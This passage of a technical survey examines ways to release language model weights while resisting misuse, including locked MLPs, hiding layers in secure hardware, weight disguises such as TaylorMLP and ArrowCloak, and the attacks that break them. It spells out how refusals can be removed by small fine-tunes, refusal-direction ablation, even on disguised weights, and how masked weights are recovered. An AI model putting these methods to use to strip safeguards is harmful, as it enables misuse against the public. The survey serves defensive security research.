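The model is small, so a single H100 GPU that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would finish all fifty runs in a little over five hours. For a model of useful size, the runs would cost much more, and the provider would also pay much more to lock it.

The evidence on harmful data is limited. Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and the locked versions needed 1.9 to 3.2 times as many tokens as the originals to reach the same loss. The models had only been pretrained, so they had no refusals to remove, and nobody measured how harmful their answers became.

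Another of their tests may more closely resemble removing refusal. When the models were trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, the locked and original versions reached 90% accuracy within ten steps of each other at all three sizes. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models had already computed most of what this task needs, so the MLPs hardly had to change. The same is probably true of a chat model that can already answer a harmful question and only has to stop refusing. The lock would then make each training step slower without requiring more steps.

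### A bound or a price

The three designs differ in how much of the model they change and in how much they depend on someone enforcing them:

| Design | Part of the model changed | Effect on harmless fine-tuning | Simplest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | One module after the last layer | Blocked up to 31% of harmless examples in the main tests | Delete the module |
| SpecDef | Matrices in a few layers, or in all | Blocks it | Merge the paired matrices, or train other layers |
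| DLR-Lock | Every MLP | Makes it slower and usually less effective | Distil ordinary MLPs back |

The gate comes closest to a partially protected release because it is small and leaves most harmless training unaffected, but it offers no protection unless something else prevents its removal. DLR-Lock needs no such enforcement, since deleting its chains leaves an attacker without a working model. However, it rebuilds most of the network and makes fine-tuning harder for every user. All three modules leave the model's internal states unchanged or nearly so, so refusal ablation should work about as well as before.

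None of them sets a limit on what an attacker can recover. At best they put a price on it. Sakamoto and colleagues define a successful lock as one that multiplies the cost of reaching any level of performance by at least some factor κ. In terms of the recovery bound, this means

R_locked(B) ≤ R_open(B/κ),

so an attacker with a locked model gets no more from a budget B than B/κ would have bought before. They prove that κ grows in proportion to d/r, which is 32 for the smallest model, but only for an attacker who stores every intermediate result. For other attacks they have measurements.

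Dividing the budget helps little when a tiny budget already brings R_open near its maximum, as it does for removing refusal. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, so at 109 times the price it would still have cost less than $22.

A lock of this kind should matter more for expensive attacks, such as teaching a model a large body of knowledge that it lacks. But there the attacker has the option of unlocking the model first. If C is the cost of an attack on the original model and U is the cost of reverse distillation, the attacker pays at most about

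C + U,

however large κ is, provided that the unlocked model is as good as the original. The lock can therefore never add much more than U to the cost of an attack, and once one person has paid U and published the result, it adds nothing for anyone else.

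## Keeping some layers in secure hardware

A safeguard is easiest to delete or distill away when the attacker has a complete copy of the model. A provider can withhold part of the model by running the protected layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. The user runs the other layers on an ordinary processor and can edit them freely. Deleting the hidden layers would leave the user with a broken model unless they could build a replacement. Researchers working on these designs have mostly studied how hard a replacement is to build, and much less whether an attacker needs one to remove refusals.

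### How the split works

TEEs on phones have little secure memory, so early designs put only part of the model in them. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used a test board with 14 MiB of secure memory for the model, about a thousandth of what Llama-2-7B needs at 16 bits per weight. It ran the last layers of image classifiers in the TEE and the earlier layers outside it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) notes that DarkneTZ left the weights outside the TEE undisguised. Many later designs scramble those weights.

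For an input x, the open layers F and the hidden layers G compute

h = F(x), and then y = G(h).

The ordinary processor passes h to the TEE through shared memory, and the TEE returns only y. The user therefore sees x, h, y and all the weights in F, but nothing inside G. During fine-tuning, the user also supplies the desired answer. The TEE computes the loss L and returns the gradient ∂L/∂h, which shows how to change h to make that answer more likely. The user's software needs this gradient to train F.

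DarkneTZ also updates the layers in secure hardware during fine-tuning, then encrypts them and saves them to the device. This keeps the protected weights confidential, but a user who trained on harmful examples would still change them. To prevent this, a provider has to freeze those weights.

A provider can instead hide the first layers. The user then sees the text that goes into them, the vectors that come out, and every weight in the later layers. Training the later layers no longer requires a gradient from the TEE, because the hidden layers do not have to change.

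Mo and colleagues wanted to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. They were not trying to prevent theft or misuse. Hiding only the output layer made these attacks no more accurate than random guessing and added about 3% to processing time. Hiding as many layers as the secure memory could hold added 10% to training time. It also made a single prediction up to ten times slower, mostly because of set-up work that later predictions would not repeat.

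### Rebuilding hidden layers from exposed ones

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested whether such designs prevent theft. They sorted ten published designs into five types and attacked one of each. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture, copies the victim's exposed weights into it, and keeps the public weights wherever the victim's are hidden. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the victim's answers to queries numbering less than 1% of the training examples. The victim returns only a label, such as "cat", without a confidence score.

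The table shows the stolen copy's accuracy for one image classifier (ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 dataset). The last column gives accuracy relative to an attack on a fully hidden model, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Design | What the TEE hides | Copy's accuracy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
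| Serdab | First four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | Small added modules | 31.4% | 1.23 |
| Full enclosure | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

The five existing designs, from DarkneTZ to ShadowNet, were little better than no protection. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the developers trained the whole model on private data before splitting it, so every exposed layer contained some of what the model had learned from that data. An attacker could also use the public model as a good starting point for the hidden layers.

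Hiding more layers helps, but a provider may have to hide nearly all of them. To reduce theft to the level of a fully hidden model, the TEE had to do 82% of the computation on average when it hid the last layers, and 95% when it hid the first. The amount also varied unpredictably. When the TEE hid AlexNet's last layers, it had to do 39% of the computation on one dataset and 100% on another.

### Splitting the model before training it

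Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TEESlice, reverses the order. The developer starts with a public model as a backbone, adds small modules ("slices") that connect its layers, and trains only these slices on the private data. The developer then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the ordinary model's. The TEE holds the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear steps, while the GPU does the backbone's large matrix multiplications.

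The vectors that pass between the two could still reveal what the slices do, so the TEE masks them. It adds a random vector r to h and sends the sum to the GPU. For a linear layer g,

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h),

so the TEE can subtract g(r), computed in advance, to recover the right answer. (The real version uses whole numbers and remainders, so that the masked vector looks random.) The TEE can also check the GPU's work cheaply. For a weight matrix W and a random vector s, it computes Ws in advance and later tests whether the GPU's result, multiplied by s, equals h multiplied by Ws.

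On average, the slices accounted for about 5% of the computation, and the model ran 18 times as fast as it did entirely inside an Intel SGX enclave. Even with 30,000 queries, attackers did about as well against TEESlice as against a fully hidden model. Most of the tests used small image classifiers, but the one language model tested, BART, gave similar results.

TEESlice would be hard to use for a partially protected release. Its check on the GPU's work would detect edits to the open layers, and its masking hides the vectors a user would need for training. Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice only for running a finished model. They suggest extending it to large language models by hiding something like a LoRA adapter, which could protect a valuable skill that the public backbone lacks. This would not protect refusal, because a user could run the backbone without the adapter.

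### SOLID

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes SOLID, a method that hides a few of a model's first layers and lets the customer train the rest. It is meant for organisations such as hospitals, which want to adapt a proprietary model but can't send their data to an outside service.

They assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the open weights and can query the model, seeing both its answers and the vectors that leave the hidden part. The attacker fills the gap with randomly initialised layers and trains in one of three ways:

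- train the new layers and the open ones together on the model's answers;
- train only the new layers on those answers;
- train only the new layers to reproduce the vectors that leave the hidden part.

The attack data were 51,000 examples, half from Alpaca and half exam-style questions. Huang and colleagues then compared the copy with the original on 16 benchmarks. Their measure is the distillation ratio,

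R(I) = average score of the copy ÷ average score of the original,

where I is the set of hidden layers.

They first hid two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers, either the first two or the last two, and used the attack that trains everything. Scores are in per cent:

| Test | Original | Copy, first two hidden | Copy, last two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.1 | 23.2 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 73.5 | 0.0 | 52.7 |
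| GSM8K (school maths) | 53.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Average distillation ratio | – | 21.7 | 74.9 |

With the first two layers hidden, the copy was useless. It kept 21.7% of the original's performance, and most of that came from tests where guessing earns points, such as MMLU, on which random guessing scores 25%. With the last two layers hidden, the copy kept about three quarters of the original's performance. The choice of which layers to hide hardly affected legitimate customers. After fine-tuning for maths, the model scored 62.4% with the first two hidden and 62.5% with the last two hidden.

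The pattern held in three smaller models. The table gives average distillation ratios in per cent:

| Model | Layers hidden by SOLID | SOLID | Only the last layer hidden | All layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | First 2 of 80 | 21.9 | 77.9 | 22.8 |
| Llama2-7B | First 1 of 32 | 25.3 | 86.5 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-7B | First 1 of 32 | 22.5 | 73.7 | 22.8 |
| Phi-2 | First 2 of 32 | 23.9 | 88.9 | 22.4 |

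The other two attacks on Llama2-70B did no better. Increasing the data to 500,000 examples raised the ratio for Llama2-7B to only 25.8% under SOLID, but to 96.9% when just the last layer was hidden.

These models all date from 2023, but a bigger reason for caution is that Huang and colleagues always start the attack from random layers. Zhang and colleagues showed how much a public relative of the model can help an attacker. Llama2-70B-chat has such a relative, the base model that Meta trained it from, and an attacker who took the first two layers from that base model would probably have a good copy before any training. SOLID's results therefore apply to a model whose first layers have never appeared in any public version. The attack also used little data by the standards of language model training, at most 256 million tokens (500,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each).

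### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for hiding early layers. Their theorem concerns a simplified transformer in which each layer computes

φ(X) = X + A(X)X.

X has one row per token, and A(X) holds the attention weights, which depend on the layer's query and key matrices. The model has no MLPs and no value or output matrices. The provider hides one layer, a fraction α of the way up the model. The attacker's copy has the wrong query and key matrices in that layer and the right ones everywhere else.

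The theorem also assumes that the query and key matrices have bounded size, that the possible inputs form a countable set, and that the attacker's substitute weights come from a continuous distribution. In the limit of infinitely many layers, there is a threshold α* between 0 and 1. If α is below α*, the copy's output, once scaled to a fixed size, almost surely has rank one, so every token ends up with the same vector. If α is above α*, at least one model keeps some distinctions between tokens for some input, whatever the substitute weights.

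The proof compares two growth rates. The attention weights for each token add up to 1, so averaging leaves the part that all tokens share unchanged, and adding the result back to X doubles it. The differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β per layer, where β is less than 1. The shared part wins if 2^(1−α) is greater than 1 + β, which gives

α* = log₂(2/(1 + β)).

With 100 layers and β = 0.5, α* is about 0.415. If layer 30 is hidden, the 70 layers after it multiply the shared part by 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. The differences grow by at most 1.5¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁷, over the whole network, so the shared part becomes much larger than the differences. If layer 60 is hidden instead, the layers after it multiply the shared part by only 2⁴⁰, about 10¹², and the differences may survive.

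This argument only weakly supports hiding the first layers of a real model. The proof assumes the attention matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which is false for models like Llama, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The growth argument also applies to the original model, unless its weights happen to keep the shared part at exactly zero, so it doesn't explain why the original works when the copy fails.

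The experiments are better evidence, and they show protection weakening gradually, rather than at a sharp threshold, as the hidden layer gets later. When Huang and colleagues hid a single layer of Llama2-7B, the copy recovered 37% of the original's performance if they hid layer 16, 51% for layer 20 and 86% for layer 30, compared with 31% when they hid everything. Where protection weakens also depends on the model. Protection held until about layer 24 in Mistral-7B, but in Phi-2 only hiding the first pair of layers gave strong protection. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding middle layers worked best.

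### Choosing how many layers to hide

Running a full attack for every possible number of hidden layers would be slow, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty:

DD(I) = average loss of the model after random weights replace the layers in I.

The provider computes the score without any training, using 1,500 examples and three random seeds. It starts with one hidden layer and hides more until the score reaches 95% of its value for a fully hidden model. The reasoning is that fine-tuning moves a large network's weights only slightly, so a copy that starts out worse should also end up worse.

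The score predicted the result of the real attack well in four models, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.98 across types of task, but the correlation was only −0.33 in OPT-350M. The score describes the starting point of one attack, so it does not measure the risk from an attacker who starts from better weights or trains for much longer.

Hiding extra layers as a precaution would make fine-tuning less useful to customers. When Huang and colleagues hid five layers of Llama2-7B instead of one, its maths score after fine-tuning fell from 29% to 21%. The model had scored 20% before fine-tuning, so hiding five layers removed almost all of fine-tuning's benefit.

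### Stealing the model and misusing it

One reason Huang and colleagues mention for not publishing all of a model's weights is the risk that malicious users will get around safety mechanisms. But the attacks they test, like those in *No Privacy Left Outside*, are attempts to steal the model. A thief wants a copy that works without the TEE, while someone who only wants to remove refusals can leave the TEE running and use the hidden layers as they are.

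With SOLID on Llama2-70B, such a user receives the output of the first two layers and can train the other 78. This setup closely resembles the experiments in which Lee and colleagues froze at least the lower half of six models and still removed nearly all refusals. Training the layers above a frozen block requires only the block's outputs, so keeping its weights secret should not affect the attack. The user could also find the refusal direction in the open layers and ablate it there.

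This is an inference from experiments on models with nothing hidden. No published study appears to have tried to remove refusals from a model with some of its layers in a TEE. The nearest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained only the open layers of Llama2-70B to favour answers that another AI model had rated highly. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers 7.46 out of 10, compared with 7.42 when every layer was open and 7.19 before the training. These ratings measure answer quality, not whether the model refuses harmful requests, but they show that training the open layers can change the model's general behaviour as much as training all of them.

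The two attacks also differ greatly in how much data they need. Attempts to steal the model failed with 500,000 examples, while Qi and colleagues needed no more than 100 to remove most of the refusals from ordinary models. A model can therefore have a very low distillation ratio and still have a recovery bound close to that of a fully open model.

Hiding the last layers would make the protected part better able to stop a harmful answer, since the user could no longer edit anything after it. But attackers copied those layers most successfully. An attacker training a copy could also leave refusals out of its training data.

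### Restricting what crosses the boundary

A provider could give the user less information than these designs do by withholding gradients, but this only matters if the hidden layers come after some of the open ones. The user could still estimate a gradient by changing each trained number slightly and querying the model again, but this takes about one query per number, or about 426,000 queries per training step for the smallest adapter that Lee and colleagues used. An attacker could avoid most of this work by training a copy of the last layers and taking gradients from the copy, or could use refusal ablation, which needs no gradients.

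Withholding activations is more effective, but it conflicts with letting people edit the model. If the first layers are hidden, the open layers can't run without their output. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes TBNet, which avoids this by splitting a model into two parallel branches, one inside the TEE and one outside. Data flow from the open branch into the hidden one but never back, so the user doesn't see the hidden branch's internal vectors. The final answer then has to come from the TEE, and a user who wants to train the open branch depends on whatever the TEE returns.

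A limit on queries would hinder theft much more than misuse. The hidden first layers don't change during the attack, so the attacker can run each training example through them once, save the output and reuse it throughout training. A hundred harmful examples would take a hundred queries, which is far fewer than a legitimate customer needs. Using the modified model afterwards takes one pass through the TEE for each new token, as ordinary use does.

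All text has to enter the model through the hidden first layers, so the provider could put a filter in the TEE and withhold those layers' output when a request looks harmful. None of these designs does this. Like other filters, it could miss disguised or encoded requests, but the user could not switch it off.

### Enclosing the whole model

The main reason to split a model is speed. Zhang and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 50 times when the whole model runs inside a TEE, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still calls this impractical for the largest models. Both claims concern TEEs in ordinary processors. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU itself, and the slowdown there is much smaller.

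Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100 GPUs. The loss shrank with more simultaneous requests or longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger effect on waiting times, which rose by about 21% for Mistral-7B and 27–30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

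In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a performance loss of 1–3% on B200 GPUs with well-configured software, and 30–40% with some standard set-ups. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low figures, but they also explain what causes the loss. Calculations on the GPU run at normal speed, while encrypted communication adds delays. Each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per generated token, sending them one at a time made each token take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%. The loss was 10–13% when training on eight GPUs, because the GPUs exchange much more encrypted data.

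The hardware guarantee depends on the chip's isolation, which must withstand an attacker who may own the machine, and on the manufacturer's keys, which certify what software is running inside. Asad and Grunseid assume this guarantee holds and measure only its overhead. Zhang and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, though they acknowledge that TEEs are vulnerable to them.

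If the isolation holds, users of a fully enclosed model can edit only the weights that the provider's software lets them train. The setup works like a fine-tuning service on the customer's premises. The provider can keep weights frozen, filter the training data inside the TEE without seeing them, and stop users from editing activations to remove refusals. The customer's data stay private, but the customer can't inspect the model or change it in ways the provider hasn't allowed. This arrangement could be a step towards a full release, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of any staged release in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025.

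## Encrypting or disguising released weights

Enclosing a whole model requires secure hardware that most users' machines lack. A provider can instead encrypt or disguise the weights. Disguising them means changing their values so that the originals are hard to work out but the model still gives the same answers.

### What encryption controls

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can't run on weights scrambled by ordinary file encryption. The user has to decrypt them first, and then holds ordinary weights. Encryption therefore controls who gets the model but doesn't limit what they change. SECNEURON's separate keys make this control finer, but a deployer can still edit every neuron they can decrypt.

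Cryptographers have ways to compute on numbers that stay encrypted. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that these methods take orders of magnitude more computation than normal inference, which rules them out for large-scale or real-time use of language models. Most proposals for keeping weights hidden but usable disguise the weights instead.

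### TaylorMLP

Wang and colleagues disguise the second matrix of each MLP block. Write z_j for the input to the block's jth hidden neuron, b_j for its bias, W_ij for the weight from that neuron to output i, and σ for the non-linear function. The neuron contributes W_ij σ(z_j + b_j) to the output. A Taylor series approximates σ near a chosen point m_j by a sum of powers of (z_j − m_j). The provider multiplies the weight into each term and releases only the products,

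Θ_n,ij = W_ij σ⁽ⁿ⁾(m_j + b_j) / n!,

where σ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of σ. The user computes the neuron's contribution as the sum of Θ_n,ij (z_j − m_j)ⁿ and never sees W or b.

Llama-3-8B needed terms up to n = 4 to keep its average score on four tests, which made it 4.3 times slower. Terms up to n = 8 made it 10.5 times slower. The delay is deliberate, to discourage large-scale use without permission while still letting people try the model on private data. The method disguised 1.31 billion of the model's weights and left the rest, including all the attention weights, unchanged.

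To test the protection, Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to retrain them. Mistral-7B's average score fell from 46% to 8%. But this attack discards the Θ parameters, which are the most useful evidence about the hidden weights.

Yang and colleagues used them. Dividing one released parameter by another for the same weight cancels the weight:

(1! Θ_1,ij) / (2! Θ_2,ij) = σ′(m_j + b_j) / σ″(m_j + b_j).

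The only unknown left is m_j + b_j. Once the attacker has solved for it, dividing Θ_1,ij by σ′(m_j + b_j) gives W_ij.

For example, let σ(x) = x², with a weight of 3 and m + b = 5. The first two derivatives at 5 are 10 and 2, so the provider releases Θ_1 = 30 and Θ_2 = 3. The attacker computes Θ_1/(2Θ_2) = 30/6 = 5. This ratio equals σ′/σ″, which is x for this function, so m + b must be 5. The attacker then recovers the weight by computing 30/10 = 3. Real activation functions need a numerical solver, but each equation still has one unknown.

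On six OPT and Llama 2 models, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1%. Rounding errors caused the few failures. The attack took less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU and cost an estimated $0.01 for the smallest model and $0.22 for the largest, which has 13 billion weights.

### Why outsourced weights keep their structure

A second family of disguises is for machines that have a small trusted execution environment (TEE) and a fast processor that the provider doesn't trust. The TEE sends disguised weights to the fast processor, which does the large matrix multiplications. The TEE then corrects the results. Let X hold one row per token and W be an n by n weight matrix. The safest disguise would add a matrix R of random numbers to W. The processor would return X(W + R), and the TEE would subtract XR.

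But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so offloading XW saves the TEE nothing. The TEE can't compute XR in advance, because X depends on what the user types. The mask therefore needs a simple structure that lets the TEE remove it with little computation. For n = 4,096, removing a dense mask takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, while removing a rank-1 mask takes about 8,200.

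*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* reduces seven published schemes to four operations:

| Operation | How the TEE undoes it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns of W | Puts the outputs back in order | Every column |
| Multiply each column by its own number | Divides each output | Every column's direction |
| Change a few entries (sparse mask) | Subtracts a small correction | Nearly all entries |
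| Add a matrix of low rank r | Subtracts the product of two thin matrices | Everything outside r dimensions |

Any affordable combination of these operations has the form

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is the sparse mask, L the low-rank mask, D the scaling and Π the reordering.

These schemes usually protect a private fine-tune of a public model, so an attacker can compare whatever stays visible with the public weights. Fine-tuning changes the direction of most columns only slightly, so comparing directions can reveal which disguised column is which. In 2025, the ArrowMatch attack did this to schemes that only reorder and rescale columns. The same researchers then proposed ArrowCloak, which also changes the columns' directions.

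### How ArrowCloak leaked

ArrowCloak replaces each column w_i with

p_i w_i + q_i v,

and then shuffles the columns. The numbers p_i and q_i differ from column to column, but the vector v is the same for the whole matrix. This keeps the TEE's correction cheap, since it has to compute Xv only once.

It is also the weakness that Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) exploited in August in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Suppose each column has three numbers and v is (0, 0, 1). With p = 2 and q = 50, the mask turns (2, 1, 1) into (4, 2, 52). With p = 1 and q = −40, it turns (1, 3, 0) into (1, 3, −40). The attacker sees that the columns vary far more along the third axis than along the others, and ignores that axis. The remaining entries, (4, 2) and (1, 3), point the same way as (2, 1) and (1, 3) in the public model, so the attacker can match each masked column to its public counterpart,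 fit p and q, and undo the mask.

In a real matrix, v can point in any direction, so the attacker finds it with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size. The masks all lie along v and add up to the largest piece. Liu and colleagues checked their estimate of v in three classifiers, and it was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

Across six model-task pairs, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The reconstructed text and image classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack used no training data or queries to the protected model, and took about 12 seconds for BERT-base. It needed the exact public model that the owner had started from; with a different GPT-2 of the same shape, it matched only 0.09% of the columns. The models were all fairly small, but the theory predicts that wider matrices make v easier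 to find.

ArrowCloak's developers argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument shows, at best, that someone who could solve Learning with Errors could break ArrowCloak, whereas a security proof has to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Learning with Errors also requires independent random numbers, but ArrowCloak's all depend on the same model weights.

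Using more mask directions makes the model harder to copy, but the TEE's correction then takes proportionally more arithmetic. In BERT-base, the stolen copy agreed with the original 96% of the time with 64 directions and 48% of the time with 512, about as often as guessing between the task's two classes. At 512 directions, the correction takes as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

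### Collapse

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary* introduced Collapse, an attack on all four operations at once. Many schemes change their random numbers regularly so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. These changes produce several disguised copies of the same weights, which Collapse compares.

The attacker first has to work out which columns in two copies correspond. If the attacker takes k columns from each copy and both sets come from the same k original columns, together they span k + 2r dimensions: k from the originals and r from each copy's mask. Each mismatched pair adds one dimension. With k = 32 and r = 2, a perfect match has rank 36 and a single mismatch raises it to 37, so the attacker can swap columns until the rank stops falling.

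The low-rank masks in different copies cover different directions, so directions hidden in one copy are visible in another. An attacker with four copies can remove these masks. The attacker then compares the result with the public model to restore the original order, estimate the scaling and find the entries that the sparse mask changed. Fine-tuning on at most 1% of the original amount of task data repairs the remaining errors. Under these assumptions, changing the disguise more often can help the attacker.

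When all the disguising operations were combined, the stolen models still averaged 90.0% accuracy over ten pairs of model and task. An attacker with the undisguised weights got 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same task data got 62.5%. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights.

The proposed replacement mixes columns instead of just relabelling them, so that each visible column combines two originals. It mixes the rows as well:

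W̃ = M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂, with XM₁ sent in place of X.

M₁, M₂ and their inverses have few non-zero entries, which keeps the overhead close to ArrowCloak's. Against this scheme, Collapse averaged only 62.2%, about the same as without the disguised weights. In one case, a sentiment task, it still reached 67%, compared with 51% for the public model alone. The low average is weak evidence of security, because Collapse relies on columns staying whole and was not adapted for the test. *Understanding the Security Boundary* leaves attacks designed for the mixing to future work and claims no general guarantee.

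### A few important weights as the key

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaLoc, which withholds a small part of the model instead of disguising it. In each layer, the owner ranks the neurons or filters by the total size of their weights and removes the top 5%, leaving zeros in their place. The removed values are the key. Anyone can hold the rest of the model, and putting the key back restores it. To update the model, the owner retrains only the key, so users don't need a new copy of the rest.

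The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-152, an image classifier. The last column gives the best accuracy the attacker reached on each dataset by fine-tuning the locked model on up to 20% of the task's data.

| Dataset | With key | Without key | Without key, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

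Without the key, the model does no better than guessing. But the recovery figures are suspiciously low, probably because the fine-tuning attack was weak. A fifth of Fashion-MNIST's training data is 12,000 labelled images, enough for an attacker to train a small classifier from scratch that scores far above 28%. Wang and colleagues did not test distillation, pruning or added adapters against AdaLoc, relying instead on the analysis of an earlier scheme. They also leave out attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

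Their theory doesn't show that removing weights lowers accuracy either. It shows that removing a share α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies an upper bound on the variance of the outputs by at most (1 − α)ᴸ, which is about 0.19 for α = 0.05 and L = 32. But accuracy can stay the same when variance falls, because shrinking every output by the same factor doesn't change which output is highest.

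All of these experiments used classifiers, and Wang and colleagues caution that abilities may be spread more widely across the weights of generative models. For a chat model, an attacker might also replace the protected weights with those of a related public model. The rule that updates change only the key applies to the owner, but a user who receives the key can edit all of the weights.

### What a secure release would mean

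Yang and colleagues try to replace informal claims about such schemes with definitions. In their framework, Train produces the original weights W, and Run computes the model's answers from them. If the scheme uses keys, KGen makes a secret key and a public key. Release turns W into the released version W′, and Run′ computes answers from W′. A scheme is correct if Run′ gives the same answers as Run, up to a small tolerance.

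They define security through games that an attacker should almost never win:

- **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives W′ and the public key, and wins by producing weights very close to W.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker also receives an input, and wins by computing the right answer with less work than Run′ needs.
- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker receives two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and the released version of one of them. The attacker wins by telling which one it came from.

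In the last game, the attacker's advantage is 2|p − ½|, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so random guessing scores 0 and always answering correctly scores 1.

They prove that a scheme that is secure in either of the last two games also prevents weight recovery. The proof for efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights takes much less work than one slow run. For TaylorMLP, that holds only for long outputs. Recovering Llama-2-7B's weights took over five minutes, while Llama-3-8B needs about a third of a second per token at its slowest setting. By those figures, which come from different hardware, recovering the weights takes less time than a slow run only if the output is longer than roughly a thousand tokens.

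Indistinguishability seems too strong a requirement for a usable model. The attacker can run both originals and the released version on the same input and see which original's answer matches. Because a correct scheme preserves the answers, it can meet this definition only if the two originals behave alike or the attacker can't run the models even a few times.

### Editing weights without knowing them

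All three games are about learning or copying the model, which an attacker may not need to do to remove refusals. TaylorMLP shows why. For each n ≥ 1, its parameters form a matrix Θ_n = W S_n, where S_n is diagonal. If r is the refusal direction, then

(I − rrᵀ)Θ_n = [(I − rrᵀ)W]S_n.

The right-hand side is what the provider would have released if it had ablated refusal from W before disguising it. (The n = 0 term also contains the output bias, and the same multiplication works on it.) A user can therefore find r in the residual stream, which is visible while the model runs, and apply refusal ablation directly to the disguised parameters.

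Users can also fine-tune a model disguised with TaylorMLP, although Wang and colleagues argue that TaylorMLP blocks LoRA because LoRA needs the original weights. LoRA only needs a layer that works, since the user can add the update to the layer's output. TaylorMLP also leaves the attention weights undisguised, and these are the only weights that Lee and colleagues' standard adapters change.

The disguises for outsourced weights have a similar weakness. Suppose the user makes the processor return XW̃ + XBA instead of XW̃. The TEE reverses the scaling and reordering and subtracts the masks, which leaves

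XW + XB(AΠ⁻¹D⁻¹).

This is an ordinary LoRA update in which A has different columns, and training could learn those columns directly if the user can get or estimate a gradient. The studies of ArrowCloak and Collapse assume an attacker who records everything but does the calculations correctly, so neither covers this kind of editing. To prevent it, the TEE would have to check the processor's calculations, as TEESlice does.

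A scheme could satisfy the definition of weight recovery security and still leave R(B), the recovery bound, close to that of an open model. Efficient inference security would slow harmful use, but not by enough to matter for a short answer. At TaylorMLP's 4.3-fold slowdown, 500 tokens take 67 seconds instead of 16. Indistinguishability hides which weights the provider started from, but an attacker can change a model's behaviour without knowing that.

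Yang and colleagues also mention preventing abuse and unintended modification as goals, but do not define a game for them. One could be based on the recovery bound. The attacker would receive W′ and the public key, and would win by editing the model until its harmfulness score passed a set threshold, with the same budget and minimum usefulness as in the bound. An authorised user who has decrypted the weights, or who holds AdaLoc's key, would start with the original model, so the encryption or lock would not affect the result.

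Even a disguise that passed this test would not stop attacks that use only the input. To be correct, the released model must respond to every input as the original does, including a harmful request followed by the first words of a compliant reply.

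## Leaving out the weights that hold a dangerous capability

A provider can publish a model without the weights that hold a dangerous capability, which leaves nothing on the attacker's machine to unfreeze or bypass. Frozen, enclosed and disguised weights, by contrast, all reach the user in some form, and the user can work around them. Removing the right weights is difficult because ordinary training mixes dangerous knowledge with useful knowledge, and maps of where each is stored are unreliable when made after training. Several groups have therefore tried to decide in advance where a model will store a subject, so that they can delete that part before release.

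### Choosing where a model learns

During training, backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find how each part of the network contributed to the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the signal on each connection by a number α that depends on the training example:

∂̃L/∂v = Σ α_vu · (∂̃L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v), over every node u that v feeds into.

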